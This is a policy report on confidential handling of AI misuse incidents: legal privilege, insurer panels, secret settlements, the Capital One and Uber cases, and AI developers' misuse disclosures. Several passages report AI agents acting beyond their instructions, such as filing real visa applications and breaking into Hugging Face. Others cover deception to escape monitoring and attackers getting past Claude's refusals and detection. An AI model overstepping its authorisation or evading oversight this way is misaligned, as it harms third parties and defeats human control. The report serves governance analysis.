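# Confidential handling of AI misuse incidents and what it costs shared knowledge of threats

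## Who handles an AI misuse incident, and what each of them knows

In an AI misuse incident, a person uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm, for example by fraud, extortion or breaking into a computer network. The people who deal with the aftermath usually work for separate organisations: the victim, its lawyers, the technicians they hire, its insurer, and the company that developed the AI model. Each keeps its own records, most of which stay private.

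Companies usually handle an incident through confidential remediation. They investigate, fix and settle it under contract or legal privilege (the rules that can keep a lawyer's communications and working documents out of a lawsuit), so the findings stay with the parties. Companies handled computer break-ins this way long before criminals had AI models to help them. AI misuse adds another record-keeper, the model's developer, which may have a log of the attack as the attacker planned it and normally has no contract with the victim.

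### Misuse incidents and control incidents

Officials and researchers are still working out what terms to use. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives working definitions from NIST, the US standards institute. It separates attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, from harm caused by an AI system's use or failure, and divides that harm into misuse and malfunction. Its examples of misuse include a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with the same AI provider. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, sorts cases similarly and classes them as misuse when there was intent to harm.

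An AI control incident occurs when an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, takes significant harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody instructed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model or tricked it past its safeguards.

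*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It excludes actions that an attacker directed, even if the attacker only hid commands in text that the agent later read.

An intrusion by an AI agent can look the same to the victim whether or not anyone ordered it. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators at a company in that position find logins, scripts and copied files, but only the records of whoever ran the agent show whether it was instructed to break in. The victim therefore needs the same lawyers, investigators and disclosure channels in both cases, and often cannot tell at first which kind of incident it is dealing with.

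The rules cover control incidents more fully than misuse. The federal practices concern only control incidents, although Hoefer notes that the White House's new AI task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks. California requires the most advanced developers to report certain "critical safety incidents". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable even if no one has been harmed, provided it materially raises catastrophic risk. Ordinary criminal use of a model is, in effect, reportable only at the scale of a catastrophe, and most fraud and extortion falls far below that. State officials considered even the Hugging Face breach to be below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance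 think tank GovAI.

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have done so. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether near misses count as incidents. The AI Incident Database includes them, whereas the EU's AI Act and the OECD define incidents by harm that has already happened. With misuse, a near miss is often a failed attempt. If a firewall stops an intruder's AI-written tool, the target may notice a few blocked logins among thousands, or nothing, while the AI's developer may have a record of the whole plan.

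### An invented example: the freight company

This section uses the example of a freight company with 400 employees. The company, the intruder and every figure are invented, but the order of events is common for insured businesses in the United States.

On a Monday morning the dispatch staff find a message on their screens. The sender has copied the company's files and quotes last year's payroll total as proof. The sender threatens to put customers' contract rates and drivers' personal details online unless the company pays $350,000 in bitcoin within 72 hours. The trucks keep running because the intruder stole data without locking anything.

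The IT manager calls the hotline on the company's cyber insurance policy. A claims handler opens a file and passes on names from the insurer's panel, the list of law firms and investigators whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. By the afternoon the company has hired a breach counsel, the lawyer who directs the response. The lawyer hires the incident-response firm that will investigate, contain and repair the breach. The company could hire the firm itself, but legal privilege is more likely to cover the findings if the lawyer does.

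The investigators cut off the intruder's access and work backwards through the login records. The intruder used a former employee's remote-access password, which nobody had cancelled, and copied 60 gigabytes from the file server over two nights. On one machine the investigators find scripts tailored to the company's booking software. One investigator suspects that an AI model wrote them, because the code has neat explanatory comments and handles errors that a hurried criminal would ignore. Nobody pursues the suspicion, because the firm's job is to close the security hole and establish whose data was taken.

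Before the investigation ends, the company has to decide whether to pay. A negotiator talks the demand down to $180,000. The lawyer looks for signs that the money would go to someone under US sanctions and finds none, the insurer consents, and the chief executive decides to pay. The intruder promises to delete the files, but nobody can check that this happens.

Two weeks later, an automated filter at an AI developer flags a customer's account, and an employee reads the conversations. The user, who claimed to be a hired security tester, had the model write login tools, sort stolen files by how much their owner would pay to keep them quiet, and draft the message to the freight company. Folder names in the conversations point to four other businesses. The developer bans the account, adjusts its filter to catch similar requests, and passes some technical traces to other AI companies. Nobody at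 the developer contacts the freight company (a real developer might) or learns that it paid.

By autumn, the insurer has reimbursed most of the payment and the fees. The freight company has settled with a customer whose rates the intruder copied, under an agreement that bars both sides from discussing it, and everyone involved closes the case.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used the company's coding agent to break into networks, write disguised tools, sort stolen data and work out how much ransom to demand. The attacks may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands ranging from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with partners.

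### Who holds which record

When the freight company's case closes, the facts lie in five places.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company | The business damage: lost customers, staff time, repairs, the intruder's messages | Any view of how the intruder prepared |
| Breach counsel | The investigators' findings, the legal advice, the reasoning behind the payment | The developer's records |
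| Incident-response firm | The intrusion path: logins, scripts, times, files copied | Proof of who or what wrote the scripts |
| Insurer | The loss: ransom, fees, and similar claims from other clients | Technical detail beyond what the claim required |
| AI developer | The prompts, the account, the safeguard that failed, traces of other targets | Whether the attack worked, and what it cost the victim |

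The developer's records are probably the richest source on the intruder's intentions, but they contain what the attacker typed, including boasts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. The report presents this only as their claim, and confirming it would take evidence from the energy company.

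Account details can also be misleading. In the same group of cases, the attackers stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer that looked up the key's owner would have identified the victim rather than the attackers.

Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that signs of harm are scattered across organisations, none of which can see them all. It is unsettled who should put them together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists a clearer division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users among the tasks ahead. ("SI" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The freight company is none of these in this attack, because it never bought, ran or touched the model that the intruder used against it.

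### Whether AI made the difference

The split matters most for judging whether AI made the attack possible, faster or cheaper, which defenders, insurers and governments all have reason to ask. Anthropic calls the extra harm an attacker causes by using AI "uplift", and tries to gauge it by speed, scale and depth. This requires comparing the actual attack with a hypothetical one carried out without AI.

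The prompts are good evidence of how skilled the freight company's intruder was, since someone who has to ask what a file server is would probably have struggled without a model. But the investigators know that the intruder got in with an old password, which takes little skill. The NSA (2026) says this mixture is common, with attackers using AI to speed up and scale intrusions that exploit poor basic security. A developer with only the prompts may therefore overrate the model's part in the break-in, which an investigator with only the login records may miss altogether.

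Speed is easier to measure but just as hard to interpret. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To judge how much of that speed to credit to AI, an analyst would want the timings of similar break-ins by people working without it, which incident-response firms and insurers have in their older case files. The AI developer can add up what the intruder's account spent on the model and count the intruder's other targets that week, but victims and insurers have the records of how much the intruder took.

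Nobody in the freight company's case has much reason to do this arithmetic. In 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, brought together more than two dozen insurers and incident responders. They observed that most cyber policies do not explicitly exclude AI-enabled incidents, so whether AI was involved matters less for deciding a claim than for understanding the frequency and size of losses. An insurer can pay the freight company without learning that a model was involved. The participants did agree that investigators must now consider whether an attacker used AI to create, disguise or speed up a breach. They also concluded that AI accelerates existing risks rather than being a new one. They may be right, but AI had so far appeared in their claims only indirectly, which is little evidence either way.

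Pooling all five sets of records would narrow the question considerably but not settle it, because the intruder may have used a second developer's model for part of the work, or a downloadable model on a private machine that no company monitors.

### Notifying, reporting and sharing

Notifying victims, reporting to an authority and sharing information with peers have different recipients and uses, though people often use "reporting" for any disclosure of an incident.

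The freight company writes to notify the drivers whose licence and social security numbers the intruder copied. Breach-notification laws require these letters, and often a notice to a regulator, so that people can protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. The letter leaves out the intruder's scripts because drivers have no use for them.

An incident report is a formal notice that an organisation files with a designated authority when an event meets a set definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, stresses that information generally flows one way, from the company to the authority. Reports are usually required by law, though companies can also file them voluntarily, according to the brief. The purpose of reporting is oversight, and an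 authority that receives many reports can compare them, which no single victim can do. An event that doesn't meet the definition goes unreported unless somebody volunteers a report.

Peers can share information without a triggering event. They exchange warnings, methods and indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that others can search for), and each contributes expecting something in return. The developer in the example is sharing in this sense when it passes technical traces to other AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum has run such an arrangement since March 2025 among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Freight companies, their insurers and their investigators are not members.

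The federal practices list publication as a further step, separate from coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. Publication makes the information available to every defender, but also to attackers.

These channels can interfere with each other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties, and it prefers to leave most near misses to voluntary exchange. Its members would bear those duties, so they have a stake in the question. The worry is still reasonable, and it also applies to the freight company. While the customer's claim over the leaked rates is open, the company's lawyer has good reason to stop the investigators from telling other freight firms about the password that nobody cancelled.

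## How lawyers, insurers and contracts keep incident findings private

The freight company's lawyer has to think about discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If drivers or customers sue over the stolen data, their lawyers will ask for everything the company wrote about the break-in. A report stating that nobody cancelled a former employee's password would give them much of the evidence they need.

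Two rules let a company withhold documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside specialists the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that privilege does not extend to the facts themselves, so plaintiffs can often still obtain login records and network diagrams. If the protection holds, plaintiffs do not get the investigators' explanation of what went wrong.

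Both rules depend on an investigation's purpose, and a breach investigation has several. The company wants to fix the security flaw, get back to work, find out whom it must notify and prepare for a lawsuit. Judges try to determine the main purpose from who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what the contract asked for, whether the report recommends security fixes, and how many people received it. Schwarcz and colleagues found that even experienced lawyers have trouble predicting the results.

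Privilege lets a company refuse a demand for documents, but it does not forbid the company to speak. The freight company could tell every competitor about the old password. It keeps quiet because talking could weaken its claim to protection and would give plaintiffs a lead to pursue. A non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, binds people who may want to talk.

### The Capital One ruling

In July 2019 the US bank Capital One confirmed a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million customers. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to help with incidents. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise in September. The report then went to the bank's legal department, board, regulators and outside auditor, and to dozens of employees.

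Capital One's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report on the data breach, but the bank said the report was protected as work product. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld an order to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). The court asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without one. Nobody disputed that a lawsuit was likely. The bank had the burden of proof on the second question and did not meet it, because the new agreement covered the same services as the old contract. The bank had also paid Mandiant from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the budget payments as legal costs.

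Other courts had ordered companies to hand over such reports, but this decision alarmed lawyers because Debevoise had followed standard practice. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the share of that lawyer's cases ending in a written report had fallen from about 75% before the ruling to at most 25% after it.

The court ordered Capital One to produce the report under a protective order, which limits what plaintiffs may do with the documents they receive, so the ruling gave other banks nothing to learn from. Discovery therefore makes it riskier to write findings down but does not make them available to other defenders.

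### From the hotline to the settlement

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from one research project with two main publications, the law-review article by Schwarcz and colleagues and *Lessons Lost*, a computer-security paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023). Both draw on the same 69 interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people in insurance and 5 others. They also collected the panels of 24 cyber insurers from public documents in 2020 and again in 2022.

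After the first round of interviews, the researchers drew up 12 general statements about the market and presented them to 61 viewers at an open online workshop. They dropped the statement that victims often replace their investigators midway, because participants said it was wrong. The breach lawyers indicated they would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary to correct instead.

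A claims handler took the freight company's first call, but at many US insurers a law firm answers the hotline. The firm recommends investigators to hire, and most callers follow its advice. One investigator said privilege was among the main selling points of the arrangement.

The names come from the insurer's panel. Investigators who want a place on it agree to prices in advance, typically about 30% below their market rate in the study's sample. A company can use a firm from outside the panel if the insurer adds that firm when the company buys the policy. Among the law firms, four (6% of the total) held 38% of the relationships with insurers, and the largest worked with 80% of the insurers.

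This gives a few lawyers a lot of influence over investigators, who rely on them for future work. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that people at the investigator's firm call the lawyer the client and the breached company the "client's client". Investigators were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyer had not requested. In the freight company's case, an investigator who wanted to test whether an AI model wrote the intruder's scripts would have to persuade the lawyer that the answer mattered legally.

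All the breach lawyers in the study took part in hiring the investigators. The contract they write typically states that the work supports legal advice, and some lawyers pay the investigators themselves and bill the client. If a security firm already monitors the client's network, the lawyer usually ends the existing contract and drafts a new one for the incident. A minority prefer to hire a different firm. This strengthens the claim to privilege, but the new firm has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside it.

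During the investigation, investigators mostly report findings orally. All but one of the breach lawyers held regular update meetings, often daily. They generally let investigators ask the client's technicians for logs directly, but wanted to be present when they discussed how the client had set up its defences. Many kept the main discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and technicians often had to leave a call once they had supplied what the lawyers needed. One investigator had learned never to comment on the quality of a client's security, especially in writing.

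The investigation then often ends without a report. None of the 23 breach lawyers in the second round of interviews always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers request a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to record all the client's mistakes. When there is a report, lawyers edit it closely. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days about whether a report could describe a server as vulnerable.

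Lawyers are more willing to commission a report when the client had strong security and the intruder got in anyway, or when the client needs to convince a regulator that it took the breach seriously. They are least willing when the investigation finds something embarrassing. Existing reports therefore overrepresent well-defended victims compared with those breached through lapses such as forgotten passwords. In AI misuse cases, this bias could make attackers look more sophisticated than they are.

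A settlement can keep the remaining findings private. The silence clause in the freight company's settlement stops the customer from warning other shippers. Such a clause cannot cancel a legal duty, so the company still has to write to its drivers. Lawsuits over breaches are rare, and many settle before discovery. When they do, the investigators' findings never reach a courtroom.

### Who goes without the findings

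Insurers pay for much of the work of investigating cyber incidents but see little of the findings. One of the largest US cyber insurers receives a forensic report in less than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Lawyers prefer to answer an insurer's factual questions by phone. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not hand over copies or allow photographs.

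Most insurers accept this because they also cover lawsuit costs, so a lost privilege claim would hurt them too. Some fear losing customers if they demand more. Lawyers say sharing a report with an insurer might waive privilege, although no US court had settled the point when Schwarcz and colleagues wrote in 2023. The common-interest doctrine lets parties on the same side share privileged material, and several lawyers thought it would probably apply.

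The lack of detail affects how insurers price policies. One underwriter said that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company rebuilt its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding, without real data. Investigators' reports alone might not have fixed this, since another insurer said that most insurers don't know how to read them. A few insurers had begun to press for more information. One had drafted policy wording that would require customers to share the reports, and another held follow-up conversations after paying a claim, though clients and their lawyers often still withheld details.

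Government agencies run into the same practice. One regulator asks only half-heartedly whether a report exists, because usually nobody has written one. Lawyers said they would brief the FBI orally but were warier of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which often asks for anything a company has given to another part of government.

The breached company can also lose out when there is no written report. Investigators said a written report helps a security team argue for funding and check its progress months later. One pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 network addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Most of the lawyers thought spoken recommendations were as likely as written ones to lead to action, but a sizeable minority disagreed.

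### How much weight the study can bear

The two figures of less than 5% come from one investigator and one insurer, and neither is a measured rate for the industry. Woods and colleagues did not record how many people declined to be interviewed. Some insurers' websites were out of date or did not list a panel. The researchers were also not confident that participants could judge whether lawyers improve or worsen security overall, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. They suggest measuring lawyers' effects directly, for example on the time taken to contain an intruder.

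The study describes the United States, and the researchers heard anecdotally that lawyers elsewhere are less central to incident response. The interviews ended in 2022, too early to cover criminals who use AI agents to run intrusions.

Practitioners gave good reasons to doubt that insurers were driving down quality. One workshop participant said the great benefit of a panel is that everyone on it can work together, with contracts and prices agreed before the crisis. Another thought that, for most claims, customer service matters more than an elite technical team. Woods and colleagues largely accepted this and concluded that insurance appears to have improved planning. A company with 400 employees and no plan is better off calling a hotline than searching online for help.

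Lawyers said they manage notification deadlines, public statements and ransom negotiations alongside the technical work. They complained that investigators go beyond the facts, citing a preliminary report in which investigators accused a victim of a pervasive culture of non-compliance. Some dismissed the recommendations in forensic reports as boilerplate or advertisements for the investigators' other services.

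These are reasonable points about how to run a response, but they do not explain why so many cases end with nothing in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues observe that the law firms most committed to secrecy tend to handle smaller incidents, which are less likely to bring large litigation costs. They suspect that stressing privilege helps those firms stay in charge of the response. The interviews cannot prove that motive, and a lawyer who does not know which client will be sued has a legitimate reason to take the same precautions for all of them.

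### Where the courts stand now

Court decisions since 2015 do not follow a single line. The table sets out six of them, several of which Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) also discuss in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Protected | The retailer ran two investigations, one of them solely for its lawyers |
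| Premera, 2017 | Not protected | Mandiant was already at work, and only its supervisor changed |
| Capital One, 2020 | Not protected | The lawyers' agreement covered the same services as the existing contract |
| Marriott, 2021 | Protected | IBM did separate work for the lawyers under a new contract |
| American Medical Collection Agency, 2023 | Protection lost | Potential opponents in court had received a shorter version |
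| FirstEnergy, 2025 | Protected | The company began the investigations because it faced legal action |

FirstEnergy came from a higher court than the other rulings, but it concerned bribery. After prosecutors charged an Ohio official in a scheme that implicated the company, its lawyers ran two internal investigations, and shareholders who were suing asked for the results. A district judge ordered the company to hand them over, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that order in October 2025 (Heller, Ongun and Laroche, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). The court held that the company had mainly sought legal advice and that using that advice for business decisions did not remove the privilege. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) quotes the judges' view that there is "no such thing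 as legal advice without facts".

Lawyers who defend breached companies hope to use the Sixth Circuit's *FirstEnergy* decision to keep forensic reports from plaintiffs. *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026), written by four such lawyers, concedes that plaintiffs will resist. A breach usually begins as a technical problem, and the security team may work on it for hours before anyone calls a lawyer. The Sixth Circuit also protects material with a business use only if the company would not have produced something similar without the threat of litigation. Capital One lost on almost the same question. *FirstEnergy* binds federal courts in only four states, so a company elsewhere can cite it, but the court need not follow it.

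The Sixth Circuit's ruling may matter more for sharing. The court held that a company gives up work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, and that giving an auditor the bare conclusions did not waive that protection. If other courts agree, the freight company could probably tell its auditor, and perhaps its insurer, what the investigators found. It would still have to be careful with the customer whose rates leaked. In the American Medical Collection Agency case, the company lost protection for the full report by giving a short analysis to potential adversaries.

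Law firms still advise caution. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation* tells companies to consider whether investigators should write a report. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* recommends a legal investigation alongside a separate technical one, with spoken briefings for the most sensitive analysis. The lawyers in the 2023 study thought it too expensive to run two investigations mainly to protect privilege, and none of them did. Even avoiding a report may not keep the findings private. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a recent federal ruling that denied protection to communications between the victim, its lawyer and the investigator.

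### Uber's 2016 breach

Companies also use contracts to keep breaches quiet, but the law limits this. In November 2016, two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and demanded at least $100,000. They had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in its private source code and copied the records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

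Uber ran a bug-bounty programme. Such programmes are meant to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them without exploiting them, and Uber's payments were normally no more than about $10,000. Sullivan's team used the programme to pay the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. They first signed under aliases, then again in their real names after Uber's staff identified them.

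The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach when the hackers' email arrived, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before. Uber did not tell the FTC or the drivers about the new breach. It became public in November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over.

In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), ruling that a company cannot authorise a break-in by signing a contract with the intruder afterwards.

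Sullivan's offence was hiding the breach from an agency that was entitled to know about it. The verdict did not make it a crime to pay a hacker or use a non-disclosure agreement. A company with no regulator asking questions and no duty to notify has far more freedom to stay silent.

According to US prosecutors, the two hackers who breached Uber later broke into Lynda.com, a training site owned by LinkedIn, and tried to extort money there too. An early warning from Uber might not have stopped them, but it would have given the police and other companies a chance to act.

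### When secret settlements make products less safe

Most confidential settlements are legal. *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, models their effect on product safety. In the model, a company sells a product over two periods to buyers who cannot tell how safe it is. The company learns how safe the product is from the first injuries, and then either keeps it or pays for research to develop a replacement. Later buyers learn what the company knows if it settles claims openly, but have to guess if it settles in secret.

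Suppose, with invented figures, that the maker of the freight company's booking software discovers a weak login system that would cost $2 million to replace. If the weakness became public, lost sales and further claims would cost the maker $3 million, so it would pay for the replacement. If it can settle the claims confidentially for a total of $1 million, it saves money by leaving the system as it is.

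Buyers in the model know that the company settles in secret, so they expect a less safe product and are less willing to buy. But they cannot tell whether the company has fixed its product, so fixing it does not increase demand. Average safety ends up lower than it would if the company committed to openness. Openness raises liability and research costs but keeps demand up. Under some conditions the company prefers it, provided that an auditor can verify the company's openness cheaply enough.

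The result depends on buyers having no other good way to learn about the danger. If independent researchers publish the flaw, a secret settlement hides much less. The model also fits sellers, such as software makers or an AI developer whose safeguards failed, better than it fits the freight company, because sellers can decide whether to fix a product that other people rely on. The freight company bore the harm of its own mistake, so it has strong reason to cancel old passwords now, whether or not anyone else hears about the incident. Its silence harms other freight companies that still have old passwords.

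### What confidentiality protects

Investigators need to be able to guess, and early guesses are often wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who decided at once that an intruder had got in through the IT director's computer. The timestamps later showed that the incident had begun before anyone compromised that machine. If someone had put the first theory in an email, it could have become evidence against the company or the IT director. Shumaker similarly argues that privilege allows frank legal analysis that opponents could otherwise quote out of context.

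The effect of confidentiality on speed is less clear. People can talk more freely when they trust that their words will stay private, and a confidential settlement probably helps a company quickly end a dispute that might otherwise take years. But confidentiality sometimes hinders the search for the intruder. Several investigators said that routing requests through lawyers slowed them down, and one warned that short-lived evidence can vanish in the meantime.

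Privacy is a stronger reason for confidentiality. A full account of the freight company's extortion might reveal which employees' details the intruder chose to use in threats. Publishing the stolen material to explain the crime would repeat part of the harm. Victims of fraud or blackmail may also not want their neighbours or employers to find out.

Unfixed software flaws are also a reason for secrecy. If the intruder had used a flaw in the booking software, other criminals could have learned from a public report how to attack every company that runs it. The software maker needs time to write a fix, and its customers need time to install it.

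Some of these reasons for secrecy last longer than others. The danger from a flaw mostly passes once customers have installed the repair, and an editor can remove names from an account of the attack. The threat of a lawsuit can last for years, which is why Schwarcz and colleagues propose a special privilege for incident response, coupled with a duty to disclose specific evidence. But even when the freight company is willing to share how the intruder got in, it will have little to share if nobody kept a record. Investigators told the researchers that attacks become hard to reconstruct when people ask about them months or years afterwards.

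## What AI developers and their testing firms disclose

The freight company's evidence may disappear within months, but the developer of the AI model the intruder used keeps its own record, which never passes through the victim's lawyer. The developer can ban the account and say nothing, warn the victim, call the police, share technical traces with other companies, or publish the case. The law seldom requires it to report ordinary extortion, so outsiders learn mainly what the developer happens to find and chooses to disclose.

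### How developers find misuse

Large developers have too many users for staff to read every conversation, so they rely first on classifiers, programs that scan activity for signs of prohibited use. When a classifier flags an account, investigators look at its prompts, files and login details, and search for other accounts that share them. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, automated detection flagged an account that someone was using to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Investigators then used traces in that account to map the rest of the operation, which included about a thousand fake social media accounts.

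Other cases start with publicly visible online activity. In September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's investigators traced about 70 such sites, all posing as independent newsrooms, to a French advertising agency with one account.

Outsiders also send tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian influence operations, alerted Anthropic to people producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The researchers knew who the people were and what the station broadcast, and Anthropic had the prompts.

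AI developers often see an influence operation being planned before anyone else does, but Anthropic says it can no longer see a campaign once it goes live. Its investigators use news reports, published research and data from other platforms to find out whether anyone read the campaign's articles.

Detection can fail even when the misuse is plain in the prompts. In one of a group of Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic's model Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Misuse through stolen access keys is also hard to block. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the attack traffic with the customers' own. Cutting off those keys would have interrupted the customers as well as the attacker.

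### Bans, warnings and publication

Developers usually respond first with a ban, which works best when the attacker still needs their model. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local machines with other models, so the ban stopped the consultant's development work but not the surveillance.

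Warning victims is difficult because the developer has to identify them from addresses, folder names and stolen files. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and industry partners about a series of thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate had broken into a software provider and taken data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If a developer warns only the provider, the customers depend on the provider to pass the warning on.

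Anthropic says that across its cases it shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate". This policy is reasonable, since some victims cannot be identified and some warnings could disrupt a police investigation, but it means that readers usually cannot tell which victims received a warning or how quickly.

Publication comes last and covers only some cases. The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited about nine months to learn of the oldest cases, though partners may have heard much sooner.

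### What the misuse reports contain

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse, and includes nine influence operations. The table shows how much the report discloses about six of its cases.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Scale | How the report describes the targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage in Ukraine and Europe | A Russian state-linked group | More than 20 organisations targeted | By type, such as ministries and drone makers | Mail taken from at least eight organisations |
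| Data theft and extortion | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several companies, and thousands of their customers | By type, such as an airline and an energy company | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
| Espionage and research into software flaws | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | About 50 organisations targeted | By type and region | Students' personal data taken from one company |
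| Political hacking | One French-speaking activist | 42 targets | By type, such as parties and media | Access to at least 14 targets |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | An Istanbul technology company, which the report names | About 1,000 fake accounts | Voters in all 222 constituencies | No evidence that it spread to real communities |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Probably an independent consultant | About 25 million SIM cards | Users of all three national networks | System still in use after the ban |

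Anthropic names several of the companies and state bodies that it holds responsible, but usually describes hacked organisations only by type. The freight company, if it appeared at all, would probably be called "a logistics company". Withholding the victims' names spares them unwanted publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but it also makes the account hard to check. An insurer with a claim from an airline cannot tell whether that airline is the one in the report, and an outside investigator cannot compare Anthropic's account with the airline's login records.

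The report gives more detail on indicators of compromise, listing internet addresses that attackers connected from, domains they controlled and Telegram groups they used. It prints a sample of the indicators for the French agency's fake newsrooms and makes the full list available separately. Other companies can search for these indicators immediately, without knowing who the victims were.

However, they may not stay useful for long. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild any tool that was caught, so a fingerprint of the old file would miss the new one. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. If so, a list published months later is mainly useful for finding old intrusions.

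Anthropic is fairly open about some of its safeguard failures. In a case involving Iranian security agencies, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, reports a similar admission about biology. Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it gave them looser safeguards. It says it can no longer say the same of today's models, and has tightened the controls on newer ones.

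The same story mentions a near miss in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Even with these details, it is hard to judge how close the request came to causing harm, because researchers can also do such work to develop vaccines.

Anthropic states that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Nine influence operations could be most of those that used Claude in the period or a tiny fraction of them, and a longer report next year could mean more misuse or just more investigators. To estimate a rate, an analyst would need to know at least how many accounts Anthropic reviewed, how many it banned for each kind of harm, and how much activity its classifiers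 covered.

OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the introduction to the February 2026 edition, stresses that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. To piece together such an operation, developers would need some form of information sharing, such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

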